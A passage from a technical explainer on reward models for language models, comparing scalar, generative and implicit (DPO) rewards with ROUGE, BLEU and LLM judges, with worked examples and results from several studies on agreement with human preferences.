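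Even on familiar kinds of instruction, reward models trained on the same preferences can score answers differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preferences, varying only the random seeds. Their accuracies on held-out pairs for summarisation and helpfulness had standard deviations below one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since several of the 16 answers may have been about equally good. The reward models were also small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters.

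A single number cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, which can happen when people weigh several qualities differently. To reproduce these votes, the gaps r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A would each have to be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the three gaps always add up to zero, so no scores can fit.

With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If 80% of the votes compare A and B, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. If 80% compare C and A instead, it ranks C first, B second and A last. The ranking changes because developers chose different pairs to label, even though people's preferences stayed the same. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when a Bradley–Terry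 model cannot fit the preferences exactly, the best fit depends on which answers the developers sampled.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula has no separate outcome for a tie. Equal scores predict a 50–50 vote, whether everyone finds the two invitations equally good or opinion is sharply divided between them.

### Why raw scores mean nothing across instructions

A reward model's training data give no grounds for concluding that a barbecue invitation it scores at 5.1 is better than a thank-you suggestion it scores at −1.2.

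Take any reward function r and add a number c(x) that may be different for every instruction x but is the same for all answers to that instruction:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Both answers in a training pair respond to the same instruction, so the number cancels:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The loss depends only on the predicted probability, which depends only on this difference, so c(x) does not affect the loss on any pair in the dataset. A model that adds 10 to the score of every thank-you suggestion fits the preferences as well as one that adds nothing. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends solely on the prompt.

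In a real network, c(x) has some value, influenced by the initial weights and training. It may happen to track something meaningful, such as how easy an instruction is to answer well, but training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, and the comparisons can't be used to check it.

For the same reason, a raw score is not a probability that the answer is good. The sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.77, but adding 3 to the scores of all answers to that instruction raises it to 0.985. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for anyone who needs probabilities, for example to decide when to trigger a safety filter.

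Developers often shift the scores to a convenient zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The shift makes the scores easier to read, but because it subtracts the same constant from every score, it doesn't remove the differences in c(x) between posts.

Eisenstein and colleagues needed a stronger fix because they wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum score, which is meaningless if each model has its own c(x). For each training pair, they added a small penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores. This pulls the scores for each instruction towards an average of zero. A positive score then means roughly "better than the usual training answers to this instruction", so it still depends on how good those answers were.

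Training on comparisons leaves the overall level of a reward model's scores arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions or the loss. If people label single answers instead, for example as toxic or harmless, adding a constant does change them, so the data determine the level.

### Comparing two systems fairly

The solution is to have both systems answer the same instructions and to compare their scores one instruction at a time. Suppose systems P and Q receive these scores:

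| Instruction | P | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite the neighbours | 5.1 | 4.7 | +0.4 |
| Thank a colleague | −1.2 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| Average | 1.95 | 1.60 | +0.35 |

System P scores higher than System Q on both instructions. If P had answered only the thank-you instruction and Q only the invitation, their scores would be −1.2 and 4.7, and Q would seem far better. Adding 10 to both thank-you scores would raise P's score to 8.8 and make P seem better, even though the preference data support the original and shifted scores equally. The differences in the last column would stay the same.

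Only the gap between the averages of 1.95 and 1.60 is meaningful, because both averages include the same constants. The constants no longer cancel if an evaluator drops the instructions that one system refused to answer from that system's average but keeps them in the other's. Similarly, a fixed cut-off such as "keep every training answer that scores above 2" may select for certain instructions more than for good answers.

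Two common summaries of the paired results are the mean difference, which averages P − Q, and the win rate, which is the share of instructions on which P scores higher. Both favour P here, at +0.35 and 100%. If Q's thank-you suggestion scored 3.8 instead of −1.5, the difference on that instruction would be −5.0, the mean difference would fall to −2.3, and the win rate would fall to 50%.

Adding instructions may not reduce the influence of such an outlier enough. Suppose the evaluator adds eight instructions, and P scores 0.4 higher on each.

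| Summary of the ten instructions | Result | System ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of P | 90% | P |
| Mean of P − Q | −0.14 | Q |
| Mean of σ(P − Q) | 54% | P, narrowly |

P's loss on one instruction outweighs its nine wins in the mean difference. The large penalty is justified if P's suggestion was insulting, but the reward model may have misjudged it. An evaluator should read the answers with the largest score gaps before trusting the mean.

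The win rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts a lead of 0.01 as much as a lead of 5. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that picking good answers requires only the right order, so any transformation of the scores that preserves the order will do. The win rate has the advantage that such a transformation doesn't change it, while the mean difference can change a great deal.

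The last row of the table converts each gap into a predicted preference before averaging. At a gap of 5, the predicted share of people who would prefer the higher-scoring answer is already 99.3%, so doubling the gap hardly changes the result. The conversion limits the influence of outliers without ignoring the size of the gaps, but it assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues reported both mean reward and win rate, which is sensible because a disagreement between the two usually comes from a few large gaps.

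### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

The reward models described so far are scalar. Generative reward models write their judgement as text, often after some reasoning. Implicit rewards come from a language model trained directly on preference pairs.

| Type | Input | Output | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | The instruction and one answer | One number | One pass through the network |
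| Generative | The instruction, one or more answers and often written criteria | A grade, a ranking or a verdict, often with reasoning | Text generation for every judgement, multiplied by any repeat runs |
| Implicit | The instruction and one answer | A number computed from two probabilities | One pass through each of two language models, but no separate reward model to train |

Scalar models now need far fewer parameters to reach similar accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest averaged 70.9% on seven benchmarks, about the same as an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. The standard 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8%. It also outscored much larger prompted judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the results published with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), though newer judges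 may have closed that gap.

Generative reward models overlap with LLM judges, and many researchers use the two names interchangeably. For example, *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes gpt-oss-20b as a generative reward model when it grades answers from 0 to 10 following a written prompt. Under the definitions used here, the model is an LLM judge in that role, because a reward model must have been trained on preferences.

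*GRAM-R²* (2025) is a trained model that writes an analysis of the answers before predicting which one people prefer. *Libra* (2025) presents a series of models that take an instruction, a set of answers and a list of criteria, and produce either a rating for each answer or a ranking. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gets a number from a model that only picks a winner by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the verdict "A". Some hybrid models write a critique and then output a scalar.

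Developers can inspect a generative model's written reasoning, although a plausible explanation may not be what produced the verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also describes generative models as better at handling unfamiliar kinds of data. The evidence for a general advantage is mixed. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long answers, generative models did better on the reasoning tasks, but most of the top reward models were scalar, as in earlier benchmarks. Reasoning seems most useful when a judge has to work something out, and less clearly useful for deciding which of two barbecue invitations is warmer.

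Generated judgements can also be invalid, whereas a scalar model always returns a number, even if it is a bad one. Long-form RewardBench tested fine-tuned judges on rating long answers one at a time, and 46.7% of the outputs from RISE-Judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, were invalid. For the smaller Selene-1-Mini, the figure was 71.2%.

The difference in compute grows with the number of answers. A scalar model needs 16 passes to score 16 answers, while a model that compares two at a time needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair. Repeating each comparison adds more. Eisenstein and colleagues used a prompted language model as a second check on their results, and sampled eight verdicts for each order of the two answers to counter position bias, so every comparison required 16 verdicts. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) proposes reducing the compute by having the model make five parallel attempts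 at a judgement and reason at length only if the judgements differ too much.

Implicit rewards come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model itself to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The change in an answer's probability then serves as its score:

r(x, y) = β × [ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x)]

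Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability it assigned before training, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The full derivation has another term that depends only on the instruction. Like c(x), it cancels in any comparison between answers to the same instruction, so developers can ignore it.

Suppose β is 0.1. Training raises the log-probability of answer A from −50 to −42, so A's reward is 0.8. It lowers the log-probability of answer B from −26 to −30, so B's reward is −0.4. B is still much more probable than A, perhaps because it is shorter, but A has the higher reward because the reward depends only on the change in log-probability.

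A developer who has already trained a model with DPO can get these scores with almost no extra work, but they are often less accurate than scores from a separately trained reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that the DPO scores generalise less well. To find the cause, Razin and colleagues then trained both types of reward model from the same six language models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score.

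| Test data | Scalar reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

They attribute this to implicit rewards depending heavily on exact wording. In a controlled test, they trained both types of model to prefer four answers expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement, then paraphrased all eight. The scalar models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time and nearly always reversed the preference. A scalar model computes its score from a vector that tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. DPO adjusts the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one phrasing of an idea more probable can make another less probable.

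Implicit rewards can distinguish good answers from bad ones even when the language model can't write good answers itself. Razin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which the model has to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit rewards distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, although the same models could not produce a single correct route. The need to learn to write good answers is therefore not a general explanation for why implicit rewards are harder to learn.

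The scalar model's advantage reverses on mathematics and programming, for reasons that remain unexplained. The results on general chat are more relevant to open-ended instructions, which allow many wordings.

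## Which scorer agrees more often with people

A fair comparison requires both scorers to rate the same answers and the same people to supply the labels. Few studies do this for open-ended instructions. Most direct comparisons use summaries or long answers to factual questions, where a source text or a body of facts determines part of a good answer. In the earlier studies, reward models trained for the task agreed with people more often than ROUGE did, but in a more recent one, two ready-made scalar reward models did no better than ROUGE.

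### Ratings of news summaries

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of scorer on 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had summaries from four systems and one human-written summary, which also served as the reference. Five crowdworkers had rated the overall quality of each summary from −1 to 1, and the comparison used the average rating.

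The reward model took the article and the summary as input, but not the reference. BERT turned both texts into vectors, and a small network learned to score the better-rated of two summaries higher. The researchers trained it on part of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times with different splits.

The last column below shows how often people agreed when a scorer picked a summary as good. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article.

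| Scorer | Saw a reference | Spearman correlation with ratings | Picks that people also rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.27 | 39% |
| BLEU-4 | Yes | 0.31 | 41% |
| Embedding cosine (BERT) | Yes | 0.31 | 44% |
| Reward model with an older text encoder | No | 0.32 | 48% |
| Reward model with BERT | No | 0.51 | 56% |

The large improvement came from combining BERT with the human ratings. Simply comparing BERT's embeddings with the reference did no better than BLEU, and a reward model trained on the same ratings with an older encoder had almost the same correlation.

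The references may also have made the similarity metrics agree less often with people. They come from the highlights on news websites. When Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries from the same collection, the references averaged 5.54 out of 7, while the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. The researchers then read 20 cases in which the article's opening sentences were rated much higher than the reference. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

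Böhm and colleagues also trained one summarisation system twice, once to maximise ROUGE and once to maximise the learned reward. The ROUGE-trained version had the higher ROUGE-1 score, 40.9 compared with 39.2. But three people read both versions' summaries of 20 articles and rated the ROUGE-trained version lower, at an average of 1.75 out of 3 compared with 2.20. The reward-trained version had the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE-trained version for 15%. The test was small, though the difference in average rating was statistically significant.

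### Choices between Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured pairwise agreement on a larger scale. Both summaries in each pair came from the same language model, so a scorer could not succeed just by rating a better model's summaries higher. ROUGE compared each summary with a human-written reference, while the reward models received only the source text and the summary.

The table shows how often each scorer agreed with an individual labeller. The last column is a length baseline.

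| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | Reward model, 1.3 billion | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, small model trained on human summaries | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Reddit posts, larger model trained on human summaries | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Reddit posts, larger model trained with the reward model | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
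| News articles, larger model trained on news summaries | 66.9% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The larger reward model led ROUGE by 11 to 13 points in every row and agreed with a labeller about as often as a second labeller did. It still had room to improve, since the majority vote of several other labellers predicted a labeller's choice 74.4% of the time in the first row.

The third row has the best summaries, since people clearly preferred them to those from models trained only on human summaries. Labellers agreed with each other less often here, although that figure has a standard error of almost six points. ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to the level of guessing. A metric that helps somewhat in comparing mediocre summaries may therefore stop helping once the systems improve.

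News articles were a harder test for the reward models, which had trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Both models still agreed with people more often than ROUGE did, but the larger one beat the length baseline by only four points, while ROUGE was seven points below it.

One of the researchers' tests helps to explain why the reward models did better. The researchers took correct summaries and swapped people's roles, for instance by changing who had ended a relationship. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Swapping roles keeps most of the words, so word overlap with a reference hardly changes. A scorer that is given the post as well as the summary can detect that the two now contradict each other.

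Stiennon and colleagues also used each scorer to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries of a post (best-of-N), then asked people to compare the winner with the human-written reference. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE soon stopped improving, while those chosen by the reward models improved for longer and reached a substantially higher level of human preference.

### Long answers and the length baseline

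A summary has a source text to check it against, but a question such as "Why do people go bald on the top of their head?" leaves more choice about what to include. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) collected 3,478 pairs of answers to such questions. Most came from two earlier projects, WebGPT and Hurdles, whose labellers were not specialists. For the rest, the researchers hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

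They tested three metrics that used a human-written reference: ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT, a neural network that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. They also trained two scorers on WebGPT comparisons, neither of which used a reference. One was a scalar reward model, based on a small model called Longformer, that took the question and one answer as input. The other was a version of GPT-3 that took both answers as input and predicted which was better.

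| Scorer | Experts | WebGPT, human and model answers | WebGPT, two model answers | Hurdles, human and model answers | Hurdles, two model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 58% | 53% | 53% | 43% | 52% |
| BERTScore | 57% | 57% | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| BLEURT | 62% | 52% | 54% | 42% | 56% |
| Longformer reward model | 67% | 62% | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| Trained GPT-3 | 69% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 51% |
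| Length baseline | 68% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 48% |

The reward model agreed with people more often than any similarity metric did in all five columns, though in the last column it led BERTScore by only one point. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts 68% of the time, slightly more often than the reward model did, and was also one point ahead of it on the Hurdles pairs with a human answer. The expert set has only 129 pairs, and the similarity metrics could score only 109 of them because the history questions lacked references. Differences of one or two points on this set are not meaningful.

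People agreed with each other much more often than any scorer agreed with them. The experts agreed on about 80% of the pairs they shared, and the WebGPT labellers on 73%. In the Hurdles pairs with one human-written answer, labellers preferred that answer 81% of the time. ROUGE gave it the higher score less than half the time, even though the reference text ROUGE used was also written by a person.

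Experts and WebGPT labellers gave different reasons for their preferences. Xu and colleagues read 50 written justifications from each group and found that 36 of the experts' mentioned factual accuracy, compared with 20 of the labellers'. Experts were also twice as likely to cite completeness as decisive, while labellers put more weight on brevity and specific detail. A reward model trained on WebGPT votes learns the labellers' priorities. Length may have matched the experts' preferences well because longer answers more often cover the whole question, though the study did not test this.

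Xu and colleagues conclude that a single overall quality score is not meaningful and recommend judging factuality and completeness separately. Their objection applies to every scorer in the table.

### Instructions about a document

In *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*, Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how well answers followed instructions rather than which answers they preferred. They took 100 short documents, including emails, reviews and news reports, and had GPT-4 write three instructions for each. Three other models answered every instruction, which gave 900 answers. Three people judged whether each answer followed its instruction and rated how well from 1 to 5.

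They agreed moderately on the yes-or-no question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54) but hardly at all on the rating (0.11), so the yes-or-no results are the better test.

For these, the table reports the AUC, roughly the probability that an answer that follows its instruction scores higher than one that doesn't. Random guessing gives 50%. The similarity metrics used generated references, and the LLM judges used none. The study didn't include a reward model trained on preferences.

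| Scorer | Reference written by | AUC for following the instruction | Pearson correlation with 1–5 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | GPT-4 | 79.5% | 0.47 |
| BLEURT | GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.49 |
| ROUGE | Large PaLM 2 | 71.1% | 0.39 |
| BLEURT | Large PaLM 2 | 71.8% | 0.46 |
| LLM judge, large PaLM 2 | No reference | 81.7% | 0.61 |
| LLM judge, small PaLM 2 | No reference | 67.2% | 0.43 |

Judging answers without a reference, the large PaLM 2 agreed with people more often than ROUGE did using references written by the same model, by more than ten points. But ROUGE with references from GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as that judge, given standard errors of close to two points, and ordered the three answers to an instruction about as well. The smaller judge did worse than ROUGE with either set of references. The study therefore doesn't show that judging without a reference is generally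 better, and the choice of model to judge or write the references matters at least as much as whether a reference is used.

These instructions suit similarity metrics unusually well. One asks for the purpose of an agreement mentioned in an email. Two of the models said, in nearly the same words, that it was to move some equipment, while the third said that the email did not specify a purpose. A good reference will closely resemble the first two answers. The AUC for word count was 42.2%, below the 50% expected by chance, so people slightly favoured shorter answers.

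The prompt also affected the results. The best judge's prompt included three worked examples, and its score for each answer was the average of seven ratings. Asking the judge to explain its ratings lowered its AUC from 81.7% to 75.0%.

### Reward models, judges and metrics on the same pairs

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) tests all the main kinds of scorer on one benchmark. The revised benchmark has 7,323 pairs of long answers to 1,618 questions. The 6,130 English pairs answer questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the 1,193 Chinese pairs answer questions from practice papers and entrance exams. The researchers deliberately paired answers of similar standing, such as two human answers with similar numbers of votes.

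Annotators with relevant training read a reference, listed the information needed to answer the question and checked which answer contained more of it. They could also declare a tie, so guessing among the three verdicts would be right about a third of the time. The accuracies below are therefore not comparable with the pairwise agreement in the earlier tables.

| Scorer | Type | English | Chinese |
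|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Length baseline | 42.8% | 52.6% |
| ROUGE-1 | Similarity metric | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| BERTScore | Similarity metric | 54.1% | 52.4% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Scalar reward model | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | Scalar reward model | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| RM-R1, 14 billion (DeepSeek version) | Generative reward model | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 61.7% | 53.2% |
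| Qwen2.5-32B | LLM judge | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| o1-mini | LLM judge | 62.9% | 58.9% |

Averaged over the two languages, the Skywork models agreed with people 54.0% and 52.2% of the time, compared with 52.6% for ROUGE and 53.3% for BERTScore. The scalar reward models thus had no useful lead over the similarity metrics. RM-R1, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, was about ten points ahead of both groups in English but not in Chinese. The best LLM judges led in both languages.

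The Skywork result is hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues say they supplied the reference in all settings, but scalar reward models are normally trained on only an instruction and an answer, so the extra text may have distorted their scores. The labels also depended on how much of the reference's information an answer contained, which is closer to what ROUGE measures than to a general preference. Even so, ROUGE benefited little from this advantage.

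Ties lowered every automatic scorer's agreement with people. A similarity metric or scalar reward model produced a tie only when its scores for the two responses matched to three decimal places, which is rare. This affected both kinds of scorer in the same way, so it doesn't explain why their agreement rates were similar. The judges could answer "tie" but seldom did. GPT-4o identified 9.2% of the English ties and 14.6% of the Chinese ones, too few to account for much of the judges' lead.

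Scorers could be similarly accurate and still make different choices. Chance-corrected agreement among ROUGE, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and several judges was low, and in English it was negative for some pairs of scorers. The reward models performed fairly steadily across English pairs of human and model answers, while the other scorers did worse when the pairs included model answers.

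GPT-5, a newer judge, averaged 62.5%, less than two points above o1-mini. Changing the judges' settings sometimes had a much larger effect. When the researchers removed randomness from the judges' output, GPT-4o improved slightly in English, but o1-mini fell from 58.9% to 5.8% in Chinese. A score that far below chance suggests that o1-mini was failing to produce usable verdicts rather than choosing the wrong answers. The model-written answers are also dated, since they came from Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

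### The advantage of training on the same task

In separate studies, Böhm, Stiennon and Xu trained reward models on human judgements of the same kind of text used in the tests, while Fan and colleagues used reward models built for general preferences. This difference could explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Böhm and colleagues said explicitly that they wanted a reward for one task, which only needs to pick out the best summaries, not a metric for every kind of text.

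In a follow-up, Fan and colleagues trained a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B on the English questions from their benchmark, using reinforcement learning that needs no human labels. Its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 68.6%, higher than that of any scorer in the main comparison. The gain is weak evidence of how well the judge would do on other questions.

More training data of the same kind improves a reward model's accuracy only slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. Their results on news articles also show that a reward model can still agree with people more often than text-similarity metrics do on new material, at least when the task is still summarisation.

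### How a weak metric can rank models well

*SemScore* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) reported a much better result for similarity. It scored each answer by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference answer, and the average scores closely matched a human ranking of 12 models. Averages can match human rankings despite the poor results on single pairs because errors in both directions largely cancel over many instructions.

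Suppose a metric gives the better model's answer the higher score on 58% of instructions. That is not much better than chance on any one instruction, but over 250 instructions the better model would score higher on about 145. If the errors are independent, the chance that it scores higher on more than half is above 99%. For two models so close in quality that the rate is 51% instead of 58%, that chance is about 60%. A list of 12 models usually contains many pairs that are far apart in quality, and these are easy to put in order.

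Averaging does not help when the errors all favour the same system. Böhm and colleagues compared three systems that extract sentences from news articles, and ROUGE ranked them in exactly the opposite order to people:

| System | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL | 41.5 | 1.66 |
| Refresh | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| NeuralTD, trained with the learned reward | 39.6 | 2.52 |

The human ratings cover only 30 articles, but the differences between the systems are statistically significant. More articles would have made ROUGE's ranking more certain but would not have corrected it. ExtAbsRL wrote the longest summaries, which tends to raise ROUGE scores, and repeated sentences in four of the 30 summaries, which readers disliked.

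The Reddit summaries show a milder version of this. Models trained with the reward model had slightly lower ROUGE scores than models trained only on human summaries. Yet people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the reward model over the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on human summaries. A metric that ranks 12 existing models well may therefore still misrank the next one, particularly if it's a model trained in a new way.

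### Where the comparisons agree and where they conflict

The table gives the best result for each type of scorer in each comparison. Figures can be compared within a row, but not between rows that use different measures.

| Comparison | Measure | Similarity metric | Scalar reward model | LLM judge | Length baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhm and colleagues, news summaries | Spearman correlation | 0.33, human reference | 0.51, no reference | Not tested | Not tested |
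| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries by the larger model trained on human summaries | Pairwise agreement | 56.9%, human reference | 69.7%, no reference | Not tested | 56.9% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries | Pairwise agreement | 55.2%, human reference | 66.5%, no reference | Not tested | 62.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, expert choices | Pairwise agreement | 62%, human reference | 67%, no reference | Not tested | 68% |
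| Skopek and colleagues, instructions about documents | AUC | 79.5%, generated reference | Not tested | 81.7%, no reference | 42.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, long answers, average of both languages | Three-way accuracy | 53.3%, human reference | 54.0%, reference supplied | 60.9%, reference supplied | 47.7% |

In every study, similarity metrics with one human-written reference were poor predictors of people's judgments of individual summaries and long answers. Four such comparisons included a length baseline, and the metrics did no better than length in three of them. Length also came close to the reward models in two of these, so a reward model's lead over ROUGE can overstate how well it detects quality.

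The studies disagree most about the size of reward models' lead. Stiennon and colleagues found a lead of 11 to 13 points, while Fan and colleagues found almost none. The second study used general reward models, harder pairs, a tie option, and labels that depended on the reference. No study has changed these one at a time, so it is impossible to say which matters most.

The studies also differ in how much a reference can help. ROUGE did poorly when the references were Reddit users' own summaries and well when they were GPT-4's answers about a document. Lyu and colleagues found similarity metrics competitive on closed questions and fact checking but close to chance on brainstorming. The strongest contrary result comes from Chang and colleagues, who found that BLEU could nearly match strong reward models on general instructions when it had good generated references.

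## Similarity scoring against generated references

Most user requests have no reference answer. A strong language model can write one, or a model's alternative answers to the same request can serve as references for each other. Another method is to have a model guess the instruction from the answer, then compare the guess with the actual request.

### A strong model writes the reference

Chang and colleagues tested the most direct version of this approach, using human votes from a 2023 release of Chatbot Arena conversations. They excluded ties and very short or very long texts. Nine language models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, then answered the same prompts. Some models refused certain prompts, so they kept the 889 that all nine had answered. They used BLEU to score the two original answers to each prompt against one or more of the nine models'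 answers, and counted the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

Two scalar reward models from the Skywork family scored the same pairs without a reference. Fan and colleagues found that this family was about as good as ROUGE at scoring long factual answers.

| Scorer | Reference written by | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 60.9% |
| Length baseline | No reference | 65.1% |
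| BLEU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU | Five strong models together | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | No reference | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | No reference | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results section. Both numbers remain in the final NeurIPS version, which Chang and colleagues posted in October 2025. BLEU with five references trails the larger reward model by 1.4 or 3.4 points and the smaller one by 2.5. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so gaps of this size could be partly due to chance. Still, the published abstract's claim that BLEU "matches" strong reward models is slightly generous. BLEU beats the length baseline by 9.1 points, and the smaller reward model beats it by 11.6.

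With Claude's reference, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with people about as often as BLEU did. The choice of metric therefore mattered little, but changing who wrote the reference moved BLEU's agreement with people from below the length baseline to well above it.

A stronger model doesn't always write a more useful reference. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers that BLEU scored, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the difference in length correlated with agreement at −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that a long text adds so many unmatched word sequences that the useful matches no longer stand out.

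BLEU's brevity penalty offers another explanation. Suppose two answers have 100 and 120 words. Against a 160-word reference, their penalty factors are 0.55 and 0.72. Against a 450-word reference, they are 0.03 and 0.06, so the slightly longer answer gets more than twice the score for the same n-gram precision. With a very long reference, BLEU starts to behave like the length baseline. The penalty can't simply be dropped, though, because neither the penalty nor n-gram precision reached high agreement alone.

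### The reference model's knowledge

One Arena user asked for the world population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian and English. The generated reference had a heading for each language and gave the figure as 6.1 billion. The answer that people preferred had the same headings and figure, and its BLEU score was 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the other answer. BLEU measures only how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference, so the better answer scored higher because the reference had the correct figure and followed the instruction.

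An answer would also gain matches by repeating a mistake in the reference. If the reference wrongly gave the population as 5.1 billion, an answer with the same number would score higher than one with the correct number, other things being equal. BLEU's scores therefore depend on the model that writes the references, so the comparison with reward models is between a small trained scorer and BLEU plus a large, recent language model. Skopek and colleagues saw the same dependence with ROUGE, which agreed with people more often when the references came from GPT-4 than when they came from PaLM 2.

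The reference writers also had an unusually large advantage, because they were mostly leading models of 2025, while the answers came from models available in 2023. A developer comparing two of today's best models would not have a much stronger model to write the references. It is unknown how much of the 74% would remain without that advantage.

One implementation of BLEU took 0.8 milliseconds per example, compared with 39 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter reward model, but BLEU also needs references, which cost money to generate. Chang and colleagues spent about $352 to collect references from four commercial models for 50,000 instructions. Claude's references accounted for $237 of that, or roughly half a cent each. That price is low when a training run scores many answers to the same instruction. Generating a reference makes less sense for scoring a single answer to a new request,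 because the system could show the stronger model's answer to the user instead.

The researchers also compared types of request, using 18,219 Arena examples, each with one reference from Claude. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code. It did poorly in mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can appear as "0.5", "1/2" or "one half". Its rules for splitting text into words also handle equations badly.

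The result for writing may not conflict with the finding by Lyu and colleagues that embedding similarity was no better than chance at brainstorming. Brainstorming was in a separate category with planning, and the writing category included summaries and edits, which have a source text, as well as stories and role-play. BLEU may also have come close to the reward models because the reward models did less well on writing, so this comparison doesn't show that BLEU is good at judging stories.

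### Why five references add so little

Moving from one strong reference to five raised BLEU's agreement with people by only about two points. The gain would have been far larger if each reference had added independent information.

To see how much larger, suppose that the score gap between two answers is their true quality gap plus a normally distributed error. Agreement of 72% then means that the true gap is 0.58 times the standard deviation of the error, because a normal variable falls below 0.58 standard deviations above its mean 72% of the time. Averaging the scores from k references with independent errors divides the error's standard deviation by √k:

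agreement = Φ(0.58 × √k)

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For five references, 0.58 × √5 is 1.30, and Φ(1.30) is about 90%, whereas the measured figure was 74.2%.

One likely reason is that the references lead BLEU to make the same mistakes. Language models often write in a similar style and include similar points, so if one reference misses what people liked about an answer, the others may miss it too. Some errors come from BLEU itself and recur with every reference, such as giving no credit for synonyms. If the errors for any two references have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

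agreement = Φ(0.58 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k))

A correlation of about 0.76 reproduces the measured result.

| Number of references | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
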